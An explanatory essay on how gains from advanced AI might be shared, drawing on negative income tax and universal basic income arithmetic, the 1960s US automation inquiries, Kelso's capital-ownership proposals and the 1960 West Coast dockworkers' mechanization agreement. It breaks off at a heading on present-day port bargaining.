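# What past automation policy proposals and income experiments suggest about distributing gains from advanced AI

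## Why AI gains might need sharing, and how income guarantees work

Distributing the gains from advanced AI means sharing the income it produces with the general public through some means other than wages. American commissions and unions debated similar schemes when factories automated in the 1960s, and the US government tested an income guarantee on several thousand families between 1968 and 1982. Governments and charities have since run many smaller trials of unconditional cash. Interest has revived with the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work and has effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution.

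### Wages, capital and the labour share

Economic growth has mostly reached people through their pay. In his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, identified labour income as the largest component of income. Wages spread income fairly widely because the ability to work is itself widely spread. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that everyone has exactly one brain. Skills differ, but nobody can accumulate a thousand brains and leave them to their children, as people do with shares and buildings.

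The difference shows up in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded stock. According to Barr, the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, while the top tenth hold 59%. If all income came from capital and were distributed as wealth is now, the bottom half of households would receive less than 3% of national income.

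Whether AI pushes in that direction depends on whether it works alongside people or replaces them. A tool that makes workers more productive gives employers a reason to bid for them, but a machine that can do the whole job limits what they can earn. No employer will pay $20 an hour for long when software does the same work for $5, and the limit falls as the software gets cheaper. The income then goes to whoever owns the software and the computers that run it. Growiec and colleagues expect that ownership to be even more concentrated than capital ownership in general, because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of firms dominate the market. They add that in countries without such firms, the income may go to foreign owners, making it harder for the national government to tax.

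There are good reasons to doubt this outcome. Barr describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports with and without AI. With AI, they took 40% less time and produced work of 18% higher quality, and those who had done worst without it improved the most. Earlier technologies also created jobs nobody had foreseen. And if AI firms compete hard enough, AI could become a cheap commodity that benefits people through lower prices and easier access to expertise, regardless of who owns the machines. Barr declines to predict which outcome will prevail. The case for a sharing scheme is therefore partly a case for insurance, and how much that insurance is worth depends a good deal on how likely one thinks the bad outcome is.

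The number to watch is the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for work. In the third quarter of 2026 it reached a notable low in the United States. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all income from production within the country, according to the Commerce Department figure in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the full year also ends below half, it will be the first to do so since 1929, the year in which the official annual series begins. That series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), starts at 49.5% and peaks at 58.4% in 1970. (The remainder does not all go to shareholders. It also includes taxes on production, the income of the self-employed and an allowance for wear on equipment.)

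The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different measure, which compares workers' compensation with output. It was at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between roughly 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). The levels of the two measures are not comparable, but both have fallen.

These figures do not measure AI's effect. About half of the fall since 1970 came between 2000 and 2012, and about three-quarters had happened by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The news site GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other forces. The latest drop is not unusually fast either. The revised *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026) puts the share at 50.9% in 2025, which makes the fall to the third quarter 1.3 percentage points. The share fell by about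 as much in 2010 and again in 2022.

Pay can also rise while labour's share of income falls. Real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If national income doubled while the labour share fell from 50% to 40%, total pay would still rise by 60%. The outcome to fear from transformative AI is a labour share that falls faster than income grows, because only then would workers' total pay fall.

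The evidence on jobs is also inconclusive. In July 2026 Barr found little sign of economy-wide displacement, citing a survey of corporate executives and a study of job postings. He also cited some evidence from the AI company Anthropic that AI has made it harder for young people to enter certain kinds of work. Other studies of young workers differ on how much AI explains their difficulties. AI can have a real effect on new entrants and only a small effect overall, because entrants are a small part of the workforce and a firm can shrink a department by not hiring, without dismissing anyone. In November Barr still saw "relatively little displacement", as Reuters reported, along with signs that AI was substituting for younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

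### Four types of scheme

Governments can share the gains in four broad ways. First, they can tax and pay out cash, either to people on low incomes or to everyone. Second, they can build up a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns finance services or payments to citizens. A payment is called a dividend when the government presents it as each citizen's share of the return on common property. Third, they can give individuals their own stakes in productive assets, which is called universal basic capital when it covers every citizen. Fourth, they can tie support to work, through wage subsidies, public jobs, retraining or shorter hours at the same pay, though this approach, unlike the other three, depends on there being enough work.

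### The negative income tax

Researchers have tested tax-financed cash more thoroughly than the other types, and the version at the centre of the early American trials was the negative income tax (NIT). An NIT pays most to people with no income and less as their income rises. Two numbers define it. The guarantee is the amount that a household with no other income receives, and the benefit-reduction rate is the amount of payment it loses for each extra dollar it earns:

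payment = guarantee − (benefit-reduction rate × earnings)

*The negative income tax*, Robert Moffitt's 1981 review of the American trials, gives the benefit as B = G − tY, where B is the benefit, G is the amount guaranteed to a family with no income, t is the rate at which the benefit falls as income rises, and Y is all of the family's income.

With a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 50%, a person who earns nothing receives the full $12,000. A person who earns $10,000 loses $5,000 of the guarantee, receives the remaining $7,000, and ends up with $17,000. Each extra dollar earned reduces the payment by only 50 cents, so earning more always leaves the person better off. The payment reaches zero at the break-even income, which is the guarantee divided by the rate ($12,000 ÷ 0.5 = $24,000).

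Under this formula, an NIT cannot combine a generous guarantee, a low rate and a low cost, so every proposal gives up some of at least one of them. Cutting the rate to 25% lets people keep three-quarters of what they earn, but it doubles the break-even income to $48,000, so the government pays many people who are not poor. Raising the rate to 75% lowers the break-even income to $16,000 and saves money, but recipients keep only 25 cents of each dollar they earn.

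### Why a universal basic income can come to the same thing

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment of the same size to everyone, with no conditions. Once the taxes that pay for it are counted, it can have the same effect as an NIT, even though it goes to the rich as well as the poor. Imagine a country of two people, Ann, who earns $10,000, and Ben, who earns $38,000. The government can give both of them $12,000 and tax all earnings at 50%, or it can run the NIT just described and tax Ben at 50% on whatever he earns above the break-even income.

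| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $10,000 | $38,000 | $48,000 |
| UBI: payment | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| UBI: tax | $5,000 | $19,000 | $24,000 |
| **UBI: net income** | **$17,000** | **$31,000** | **$48,000** |
| NIT: payment | $7,000 | $0 | $7,000 |
| NIT: tax | $0 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| **NIT: net income** | **$17,000** | **$31,000** | **$48,000** |

Both budgets balance, and Ann and Ben end up with the same money either way. A person with earnings Y has Y − tY + G under the UBI and Y + (G − tY) under the NIT, which are equal. Above break-even, G − tY is negative, so the person owes tax under the NIT instead of receiving a payment. This result depends on both plans using the same tax schedule. If the government taxed Ben at 30% under the NIT and 50% under the UBI, his net income would differ.

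The gross costs differ greatly. The UBI passes $24,000 through the treasury and the NIT passes $7,000, although each moves $7,000 from Ben to Ann. A critic who multiplies a UBI by the whole population and a supporter who quotes only the net transfer may therefore both have calculated correctly.

The two also look different to the people involved. Ben receives a cheque under the UBI but only a tax bill under the NIT, while Ann's NIT payment is one for people on low incomes. How a payment is labelled affects who takes part. Moffitt thought that some families had undoubtedly refused to join the American trials because they did not want to be welfare recipients, and he put participation in the welfare programmes of the time anywhere from about 20% to 90%. An NIT office needs regular income reports to work out payments, so a person who loses a job may have to wait for the money. A UBI arrives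 regardless of income, and the tax office settles up later. An NIT usually counts the whole family's income, so one spouse's earnings reduce the other's support, while a UBI goes to each person separately.

Under either design, the government must decide what to tax. Suppose that AI takes over Ann's job and her $10,000 becomes extra investment income for Ben. The country's total income is still $48,000, so a 50% tax on all income still pays for the guarantee. A 50% tax on wages alone would raise only $19,000, enough for $9,500 each, and Ann would have no other income. Growiec and colleagues accordingly favour funding a UBI with taxes on capital.

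### How payments affect work, and how to measure it

An income guarantee can reduce work in two ways. The income effect is that people work less because they are richer. With $12,000 coming in, a parent may drop an evening shift that the family no longer needs. The substitution effect is that people work less because each extra hour pays less. At a wage of $15 and a benefit-reduction rate of 50%, an hour of work adds only $7.50 to a person's income. An NIT has both effects on people below the break-even income, and so does the matching UBI, because it gives people the same choices between money and time. A dividend from a public fund has an income effect but no substitution effect, as long as the dividend doesn't shrink when people earn more and isn't funded by a new tax on earnings.

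The two effects can also oppose each other. A higher benefit-reduction rate discourages work by reducing the gain from each hour worked, but encourages it by making recipients poorer. Moffitt points out that theory alone cannot determine which effect is stronger. This is one reason to run experiments.

Comparing people who receive a low-income payment with people who don't would give a misleading estimate of how the payment affects work, because people whose incomes are low enough to qualify already work less on average. Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers draw a sample of eligible people and use chance to decide who receives the payment and who goes into the comparison group. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, in motivation and health as well as wages, so a later difference in hours worked beyond what chance would produce reflects the payment. If the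 comparison group can claim ordinary welfare benefits, the experiment measures the new scheme against those benefits rather than against no support.

Some people assigned to receive payments turn them down, and others drop out. An intention-to-treat estimate is the average difference between everyone assigned to the programme and everyone assigned to the comparison group, whether or not they took it up. Suppose researchers offer payments to 1,000 people, of whom 800 accept and cut their work by two hours a week, and 200 refuse and change nothing. The intention-to-treat estimate is a fall of 1.6 hours a week. The 200 stay in the calculation because those who refuse may well be the keenest workers, and leaving them out of one group only would undo the balance created by random assignment. The estimate also shows what happens when a government makes the offer. Researchers still have to track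 down the people who left.

Even a well-run trial leaves out much of what a national scheme would involve. A few thousand recipients hardly affect local wages, prices, or what neighbours think of someone who stays at home. They also don't usually face the new taxes that a permanent programme would need, so a trial reproduces Ann's side of the table far better than Ben's.

### Three tests

A scheme for sharing the gains from AI has to do well on three tests. The first is the labour response, the change in employment, hours or earnings that a payment causes. People who stop working pay less tax and, under a negative income tax (NIT), draw larger payments, so a strong response makes the scheme more expensive for everyone else. The response would matter less in an economy where machines did most of the work, but until then human workers would still produce much of the output.

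The second is political durability, which means whether a scheme becomes law, survives changes of government and keeps its real value. Repeal is the obvious danger, but neglect can do similar damage. If prices rise by 3% a year, a payment fixed at $12,000 loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in a decade, even if no one votes to cut it.

The third test is legitimacy, meaning whether both the people who pay for a scheme and those who receive money from it accept it as rightful. Trials provide little evidence on this because the recipients have agreed to take part and the payers are mostly not observed. Votes, surveys and the history of real programmes are better guides. An NIT and a UBI that leave everyone with the same net income should affect how much people work in much the same way, yet voters who would defend a cheque sent to every household may resent one sent only to the poor.

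## What the automation inquiries of the 1960s predicted and proposed

In early 1964 about one American worker in eighteen was unemployed, although the economy had been growing for three years. A private committee attributed this to machines making human labour unnecessary, while a presidential commission blamed the government for letting total spending grow too slowly. Although they disagreed about the cause, both groups favoured some kind of guaranteed income.

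### The Triple Revolution memorandum

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three upheavals: nuclear weapons, the worldwide demand for human rights, and "cybernation", its word for joining computers to self-regulating machines. The 26 people who signed the covering letter included the chemist Linus Pauling, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. They expected cybernation to deliver almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. But Americans relied mainly on jobs for the income to buy that output, so they expected that workers who lost their jobs would buy less, goods would go unsold, and more workers would lose their jobs.

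As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average. Unemployment had not dropped below 5.5% in the 1960s, and it was around 15% for teenagers and 30% for Black teenagers. The committee thought the official count was far too low because it left out people who had given up looking for work. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official figure.

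The memorandum claimed that private industry had almost stopped creating jobs. Of 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962, the committee credited only 200,000 to industry's own efforts. Ben Seligman, a union research director who had signed the memorandum, broke down what seems to be the same total in Commentary that year, though he dated it to 1957–63. He attributed 46% of the growth to direct government hiring, 19% to government purchases from firms, 16% to nonprofit institutions and 14% to part-time jobs in private business. The remaining 5%, or about 215,000, were full-time jobs created by private demand.

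The private share is only 5% because it excludes part-time jobs and private jobs that depend on government spending, such as building missiles for a contractor. Machines had taken neither kind of job, and counting both raises the share to 38%, or about 1.6 million jobs. The breakdown is good evidence that employment had come to depend on government spending, but poor evidence that machines were abolishing work.

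The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right", in place of unemployment insurance and relief. It named no amount, no cost and no rule for how earnings would affect the payment, so the proposal could have been either a universal basic income or a negative income tax. It was more specific about the transition, for which it proposed training an extra 100,000 teachers a year, spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, building as many as a million low-cost homes a year and making more use of excess profits taxes. It also wanted the government to use its licensing powers to regulate how fast cybernation spread.

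Lee White, an assistant special counsel, replied for the White House on 6 April. He listed what Johnson was already doing, including the war on poverty and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. He promised "thoughtful consideration" and did not mention the guaranteed income.

### The commission's diagnosis

Johnson had asked for that commission in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964) on 9 March, thirteen days before the committee wrote to him, so it was not a response to the memorandum. The hearing record in the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) confirms that senators had been introducing bills for something similar since July 1963. The signers of the memorandum knew of the plan, and their covering letter praised its spirit but predicted that it would fall short.

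The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, whose fourteen members Johnson appointed in December 1964, issued its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. The business members included Edwin Land of Polaroid and Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments. Three members led unions, including Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, and Whitney Young came from the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. The only two economists were Howard Bowen, who chaired the commission, and Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Thomas Watson Jr., the chairman of IBM, joined in July 1965 after another member died. He took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers, because IBM made and sold them. These recommendations included a national computer system for matching workers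 with vacancies.

The commission separated two things that the memorandum had run together. Technology helped to decide which workers lost their jobs, and in which towns and trades. Total spending decided how many people were out of work across the whole country and how long they stayed that way. In the commission's phrase, "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The reasoning is mostly arithmetic. If each hour of work yields more, and more people want to work, the economy has to produce and sell more just to keep unemployment where it is:

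output growth needed = productivity growth + labour-force growth − decline in average hours

The commission expected productivity to grow by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, and average hours to fall by perhaps 0.3% or 0.4%. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year before unemployment could fall, yet the members admitted that the economy had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5% for any long period. Their remedy was to cut taxes or raise public spending whenever private spending fell short.

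The commission was also less alarmed by the productivity figures. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year before 1947 and by 3.2% a year since, but the later figure was only 2.5% when farming was excluded. Daniel Bell, a sociologist on the commission, had explained in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 that computers had little to do with the difference. Better-paid factory jobs had drawn surplus workers off the farms, so output per remaining farm worker rose sharply.

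Bell also had evidence from the federal government, which he considered the heaviest user of automation. A survey of ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 people over three years. Of these, 77% moved to another post at the same level and no more than 2%, around 30 people, lost their jobs. Bell did not think every employer would do as well. The government could reassign people because it was growing, but in a shrinking trade the same machines would have put them out of work, as printers faced.

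### Public jobs, schooling and an income floor

The commission pictured the labour market as a queue, with the workers employers most wanted at the front. When demand rises, employers hire further down the queue. Education moves a person forward, but if the number of jobs stays the same, someone else moves back. The members therefore wanted to use tax and spending policy to draw workers from the front of the queue and public jobs to employ those at the back.

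The commission asked for about $2 billion to create 500,000 full-time public service jobs in the first stage of a five-year programme. That is about $4,000 a job, while the Triple Revolution committee's estimate for public works implied $5,000 to $6,700. The money would go to hospitals, schools, parks and home care, which the commission thought could employ 5.3 million workers with modest skills. It also proposed free public education through grade 14, or two years of community college or technical school after high school.

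The commission wanted a floor under family income for people who could not work or should not have to. Existing public assistance reached fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty, and recipients lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar they earned. The commission asked Congress to seriously study a negative income tax, which the economists Milton Friedman, Robert Lampman and James Tobin had each proposed in some form. It estimated the cost at $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

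The plans' costs varied widely, mostly because their guarantees differed in size. One of the $2 billion plans would have paid families 14% of the tax exemptions and deductions they were too poor to use. A family with $3,500 of these and no income would have received $490 a year, less than $10 a week. It would have lost only 14 cents of this payment for each dollar earned, so the plan would have done little to discourage work. The plan was cheap, but it paid too little to live on. Closing half the gap between poor families' incomes and the poverty line would have cost $5 billion to $8 billion.

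The commission argued that rising productivity had made a decent minimum income affordable, and that families without an earner, disabled people and the old needed one whether or not a machine had displaced anybody. Its case for an income floor did not depend on a prediction that jobs would disappear. "Our concern here is for economic progress, not fear of technological change", the members wrote. This case was stronger than the committee's argument from mass unemployment because it would hold up when the unemployment rate fell and gain force as the country grew richer.

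The report was unanimous, but members disagreed about parts of it. Reuther, the other two union leaders, Young and the public relations consultant Anna Rosenberg Hoffman thought that it lacked urgency and that the remaining obstacles were political. Haggerty and Philip Sporn, of the American Electric Power Company, complained that it gave technology too little credit. The union leaders, along with Bell and Young, wanted national economic planning, while Sporn thought that even an official body to discuss national goals would deny "the essence of a free society".

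The NIT caused less disagreement. The union leaders and Young attached the only note to that passage, asking also for federal minimum standards for welfare payments until the new allowance was fully in place, because they had seen states cut welfare when recipients gained income from another source.

### Kelso's alternative: own the machines

Louis Kelso, a San Francisco corporate lawyer, shared the Triple Revolution committee's view of technology but rejected its remedy. In the summer of 1964, Life brought his ideas to a mass audience in *Machine Wants Our Jobs, Let's Buy It*. The magazine's editors called the committee's free incomes "instant socialism" and preferred to let workers live off dividends as their pay declined. They guessed, without survey evidence, that Americans would accept a solution based on private property more readily than one run by the government.

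In *Poverty's Other Exit*, Kelso (1965) argued that labour and capital both produce wealth, and that technology steadily shifts the work from labour to capital. Most families own only their labour, so they become poorer relative to what the economy could provide, and the government then has to redistribute income from capital owners. Kelso wanted to spread the ownership of capital instead. His favourite example was General Motors, which planned to add $3.2 billion of new plant in two years without gaining one new shareholder, because companies financed expansion from the savings and credit of people who already owned capital.

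Kelso called for a Full Production Act, under which Congress would aim to let every household earn what it reasonably wanted through work, capital or both. He also called for a cabinet secretary to promote capital ownership. With the philosopher Mortimer Adler, he had also proposed a Capital Diffusion Insurance Corporation, which would guarantee bank loans for buying newly issued shares, much as the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages. People could then acquire capital without having saved first. Kelso and Patricia Hetter wrote in *Are Machines Supposed to Make Work?* (1965) that this mattered because workers whose labour is losing value are the least able to save.

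The loan would be hard to repay. Suppose a household borrows $10,000 at 5% to buy shares in a company that earns 10% on its capital. The shares' portion of the profit is $1,000 a year. If corporation tax takes half, the remaining $500 covers only the interest on the loan, even if the company pays out all of it. Kelso therefore also wanted to change the corporate tax laws and have companies pay out more of their earnings. The government would then have to replace the lost revenue, and its insurance fund would bear the losses when companies failed.

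Kelso had one working model, the employee stock ownership plan. According to CLEO's *The Kelso Institute*, a page in an online library on employee ownership, he invented it in 1956 so that the staff of a small newspaper chain could buy out its retiring owners. Congress later gave such plans tax advantages. But the plans give shares to a company's employees, so they are of little use to people who have already lost their jobs.

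### How the forecasts fared

Unemployment fell from 5.4% in early 1964 to about 4% by the time the commission reported. During that period, Johnson's tax cut took effect and the Vietnam War began to add to government spending. Seligman had compared the tax cut to holding a match to Antarctica, predicting in Commentary that it would do almost nothing for displaced miners, packinghouse workers and others whose skills employers no longer wanted.

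This was a proper test of the two diagnoses. If machines had put unskilled people beyond employment, extra spending should have helped the educated and left the rest behind. The opposite happened in 1965:

| Schooling | Unemployment before | Unemployment after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| High school only | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| College degree | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The commission added that young people and Black workers had gained more than their share of the new jobs. "The Triple Revolution" had called promises of jobs to these groups a cruel hoax.

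One objection is that war spending brought unemployment down. The committee had said all along that military and space budgets were propping up employment, with 6 to 8 million jobs depending on them directly. But unemployment had already dipped below 5% by August 1965, as Bell noted, before most of the war spending. And if military orders could put unskilled people back to work, the economy still needed their labour. The war makes it harder to tell whether peacetime policy could have done as much, but it does not show that the jobs had gone for good.

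Some of the alarm also came from confusing gross job losses with net losses. Kelso wrote that 35,000 to 70,000 jobs were disappearing a week, or 1.8 to 3.6 million a year. That may have been true, but total employment still grew by about 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965 because employers were creating jobs even faster.

The commission's optimism about employment was largely borne out in the late 1960s but not in 1975. Official unemployment averaged below 4% in each year from 1966 to 1969, although it missed the commission's target of 3.5% by the start of 1967. The commission's projections for 1975 assumed 3% unemployment, but the actual rate was 8.5%, and prices rose by about 9% that year. The commission had said that any rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy, which makes its forecast hard to prove wrong. In a December 1966 review of the report in The New York Review of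 Books, the economist Wassily Leontief asked what would stop higher spending from raising wages and prices instead of creating jobs. He exaggerated in saying that the commission had not raised the matter, since it mentioned inflation several times, but it had no real answer.

Congress adopted little of the programme as the commission had designed it. The NIT did get its serious study in the federal trials that began in 1968, and President Richard Nixon proposed a version of it in his Family Assistance Plan, which Congress never passed. Congress funded public service jobs on a large scale in the 1970s but stopped in the early 1980s. Free education through grade 14 became policy in some states but not nationally.

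### Wrong about the date, or wrong about the machines?

The committee wrongly expected its crisis to arrive in the very near future. Brozen (1966), in *Automation*, pointed out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had already predicted "a decade or more of ruin and despair" from automation in 1949, and that the expected date of the catastrophe had been pushed back repeatedly since. The labour share, which should have been falling if machines were replacing workers across the economy, was still rising and did not peak until 1970. Given this record, a prediction that work will end within a few years should require stronger evidence than a run of good productivity figures and a high unemployment rate.

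The failure is much weaker evidence of what would happen if machines could do nearly everything, because the computers of 1964 could not. The commission looked only ten years ahead and explicitly did not address the distant future.

Leontief made the point with a fable about horses. The number of horses in the United States rose until 1910, when there were about 20 million. A commission of horses meeting in 1907 could have looked back on decades of rising employment and more oats per head, projected the trend forward, and recommended enough spending to keep every horse at work. Trucks and tractors then arrived, and no amount of deficit spending could have saved the draught horse. Output per farm horse would have soared because farms were producing more with fewer horses, and any horse that owned shares would have prospered.

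Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own property and vote. Leontief thought the vote especially important, because in a rich democracy income depends more and more on political power. He saw automation as raising the question of how national income would be divided between workers and the owners of capital, and he criticized the commission for never asking it. But he thought its suggestion of minimum income payments, if taken seriously, could by itself offset any effect of labour-saving machines on labour's share of income.

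The commission's main remedy was more spending, which creates work for people only as long as people are the cheapest way to meet some of the new demand. The commission never stated this condition. It held in 1965, and employers hired workers they had previously passed over. But two of the memorandum's signers, Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald, had already dissented in a footnote from the Ad Hoc Committee's own plans for public works and housing, arguing that machines would take the new jobs too.

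## Contracts that paid workers for accepting machines

In October 1960, more than three years before the Triple Revolution committee wrote to Johnson, dockworkers on the US Pacific coast agreed to let machines do part of their work in return for a $29 million fund. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargained for shipping lines and port operators. Under the agreement, the union also gave up many of the rules that had kept crews large.

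### What each side gave and got

The union had bargaining power because its members controlled the loading of ships. From 1934 through the 1940s they used it to win minimum crew sizes and safer work, according to IBEW 1245's *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves in an industry* (2017), a history published by a branch of the electrical workers' union. Some of the rules protected men from exhausting loads, while others only created work. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes crews of eight in which four men drank coffee and played cards while the other four worked.

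By 1957 Harry Bridges, the union's president, and his colleagues doubted that they could hold machines off much longer. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) adds that they saw trucks and railways taking coastal cargo and feared the government might impose a worse settlement. They informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen had acquired through the work rules.

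The main changes, drawn from the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), were these:

| | Before | From October 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Men in a ship's hold | Eight | At least four, or six to unload by hand and eight to load by hand |
| Weight of a sling load | Up to 2,100 pounds for many goods | The old limit where men still worked in the old way; elsewhere, whatever was safe and practical |
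| Goods on pallets | Workers moved them to another pallet on the dock | Straight from truck to ship, or the reverse |

An employer who introduced a new method had to discuss the crew size with the union, but could impose its own number until an arbitrator ruled. Workers could object to an onerous workload, but had to keep working during the dispute unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety. Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, complained that the heavier loads spread to cargo that men still moved by hand, and cited a union bulletin reporting that the accident rate rose 20% in the first year.

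In exchange, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a jointly run fund, which already held $1.5 million from a 1959 deal. The yearly payment was about 5% of the longshore payroll, which by Keesling's figures was $98 million in 1960. The employers were paying for uninterrupted work as well as new rules, and could withhold up to $13,650, roughly a day's contribution, for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement.

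The employers also promised not to lay off fully registered workers because of automation. Much of the fund went to encouraging older men to retire, which left more work for the others. A man with 25 years' service received $7,920 on retiring at 65, or could leave as early as 62 and receive the same sum in 36 monthly payments.

### A pay guarantee with narrow conditions

The fund also backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week. The guarantee covered only fully registered longshoremen and clerks, known as A men, who were offered work first. It applied when the average hours of a worker's group in his port fell below 140 over four weeks because of the new machines and methods, but not when they fell because of poor trade.

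To separate the two causes, the fund's trustees compared each port's tonnage with its average for 1959 and 1960. Under the rules that the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded, if a port's tonnage was a fifth below that average, a worker's earnings over the previous 48 weeks counted as 25% higher than they were. Earnings of $4,000 thus counted as $5,000, above the usual limit of $4,800, so the worker got nothing. The trustees could make this comparison because ports weighed their cargo. It would be much harder to tell whether a design studio had lost a client to AI or to a recession.

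The guarantee was also capped. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion, so the workers bore the risk that machines would spread faster than expected.

### From surplus to strike

The fund was not strained in this way in its first term. Between 1960 and 1966, by Keesling's figures, the cargo moved per hour of work rose by 40%. Total hours also rose, from 23.8 million to 26.7 million, because trade grew even faster, helped by war shipments to Vietnam. According to Carlsson, the fund had $13 million left in 1966. Most of it went on a bonus of about $1,223 for each of 8,726 A men, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). A new five-year contract raised the employers' contribution to $6.9 million a year and the retirement bonus to $13,000, but ended the weekly guarantee. Four of the larger ports voted against the contract.

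It was a bad time to give up the insurance because shipping lines were turning to containers, large metal boxes that a crane can lift whole and workers can pack far from the docks. Hours fell to 19.7 million in 1970. The fund ran out in mid-1971, and the union estimated that it was about $890,000 short of what it owed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (1974). The employers later made up the difference.

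On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 longshore workers went on strike. They closed West Coast ports for 134 days in all, with a break forced by a court injunction, and returned to work in February 1972. They wanted a pay guarantee again, and they wanted the work of packing containers, which was going to warehouse workers in the Teamsters union. In June, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972), the union had asked for 40 hours' pay a week for A men and 35 for the less senior B men, while the employers had offered A men 35. The settlement gave A men 36 hours, one more than the employers had offered, and B men 18. It capped the employers' liability at $5.2 million a year.

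Boyden's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* blames the union's leaders. They let military cargo move throughout the strike, and ILWU members in Canada handled American goods that crossed the border by truck and rail. The leaders also delayed resuming the strike after the injunction expired, and by the time it resumed, the number of ships it could trap had fallen from 230 to 47. Better leadership might have prevented some of these problems, but the union's leverage would still have depended on shippers having no other route.

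In 1973 the employers raised yearly funding for the guarantee to $6 million and released it in weekly instalments of about $115,000. Split evenly among the 13,000 dockworkers, each instalment would have covered about 1.6 hours of work per person at the basic wage of $5.50 an hour. The money could support a minority who had run short of work, but not the coast's whole workforce in a slump. Workers also had to be available from Monday to Friday to claim it, so the guarantee is poor evidence of how people would respond to an unconditional income.

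### Who gained and who was left out

The A men did well. Air Freight News reports that Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director until 1967, wrote in 1979 that earnings had risen and that "no one has been laid off". Fairley had taken part in the negotiations and was judging his own work, but pay figures support his claim about earnings. In Keesling's table, labour cost per hour rose from $4.13 in 1960 to $15.53 in 1977, while consumer prices roughly doubled.

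Many of the jobs still disappeared. Hours fell to 12.0 million by 1977, half the 1960 level. By the Bureau's count, the number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast dropped from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. Older men retired, and the union and employers jointly restricted hiring, so much of the loss fell on people who would otherwise have become longshoremen. These people received no compensation and do not appear in any count of layoffs.

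B men already worked on the docks, but they had little protection and took the jobs that A men had passed over. Weir wrote that they paid union dues but had no vote and no share in the fund, although the cargo they moved helped to finance it. In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 of them after secret trials, and by his account more than 80% of those expelled were Black. Weir was a fierce opponent of Bridges, but his complaint about the fund matches the text of the 1960 memorandum. Boyden describes the B men holding sit-down strikes in employers' offices and playing a militant part in the 1971 strike, which won them half the A men's guarantee.

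The employers kept most of the early gains. They paid $29 million into the fund during the first agreement, while Carlsson estimates that they saved about $200 million. Keesling values the hours saved since 1960 at each year's wages, which gives savings of roughly $130 million by mid-1966 and nearly $4.1 billion by 1977. The fund was therefore worth between a seventh and a quarter of the savings during its first term, and nearly all the savings came later.

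Longshoremen recovered some of the later gains through higher wages, but as a group they received a shrinking share of the value of each ton. Between 1960 and 1977, the payroll grew by 90%, slightly less than prices did, while cargo nearly tripled. Individual workers still prospered because far fewer of them shared the payroll.

Kaiser Steel and the steelworkers' union agreed to share savings instead of setting a price in advance. Time reported that workers received 32.5% of whatever the company saved each month through higher productivity or cheaper supplies, and that no one would lose a job to automation under the plan. In March 1963, Kaiser spent $962,000 less than it would have at 1961 costs. The workers' share was about $313,000, and 3,930 employees received an average of $79 each, according to Time. A percentage protects workers from accepting too little, because their payments grow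 with the savings. But they receive nothing in a month without savings, and people who don't work for the company are still left out.

### Port bargaining today

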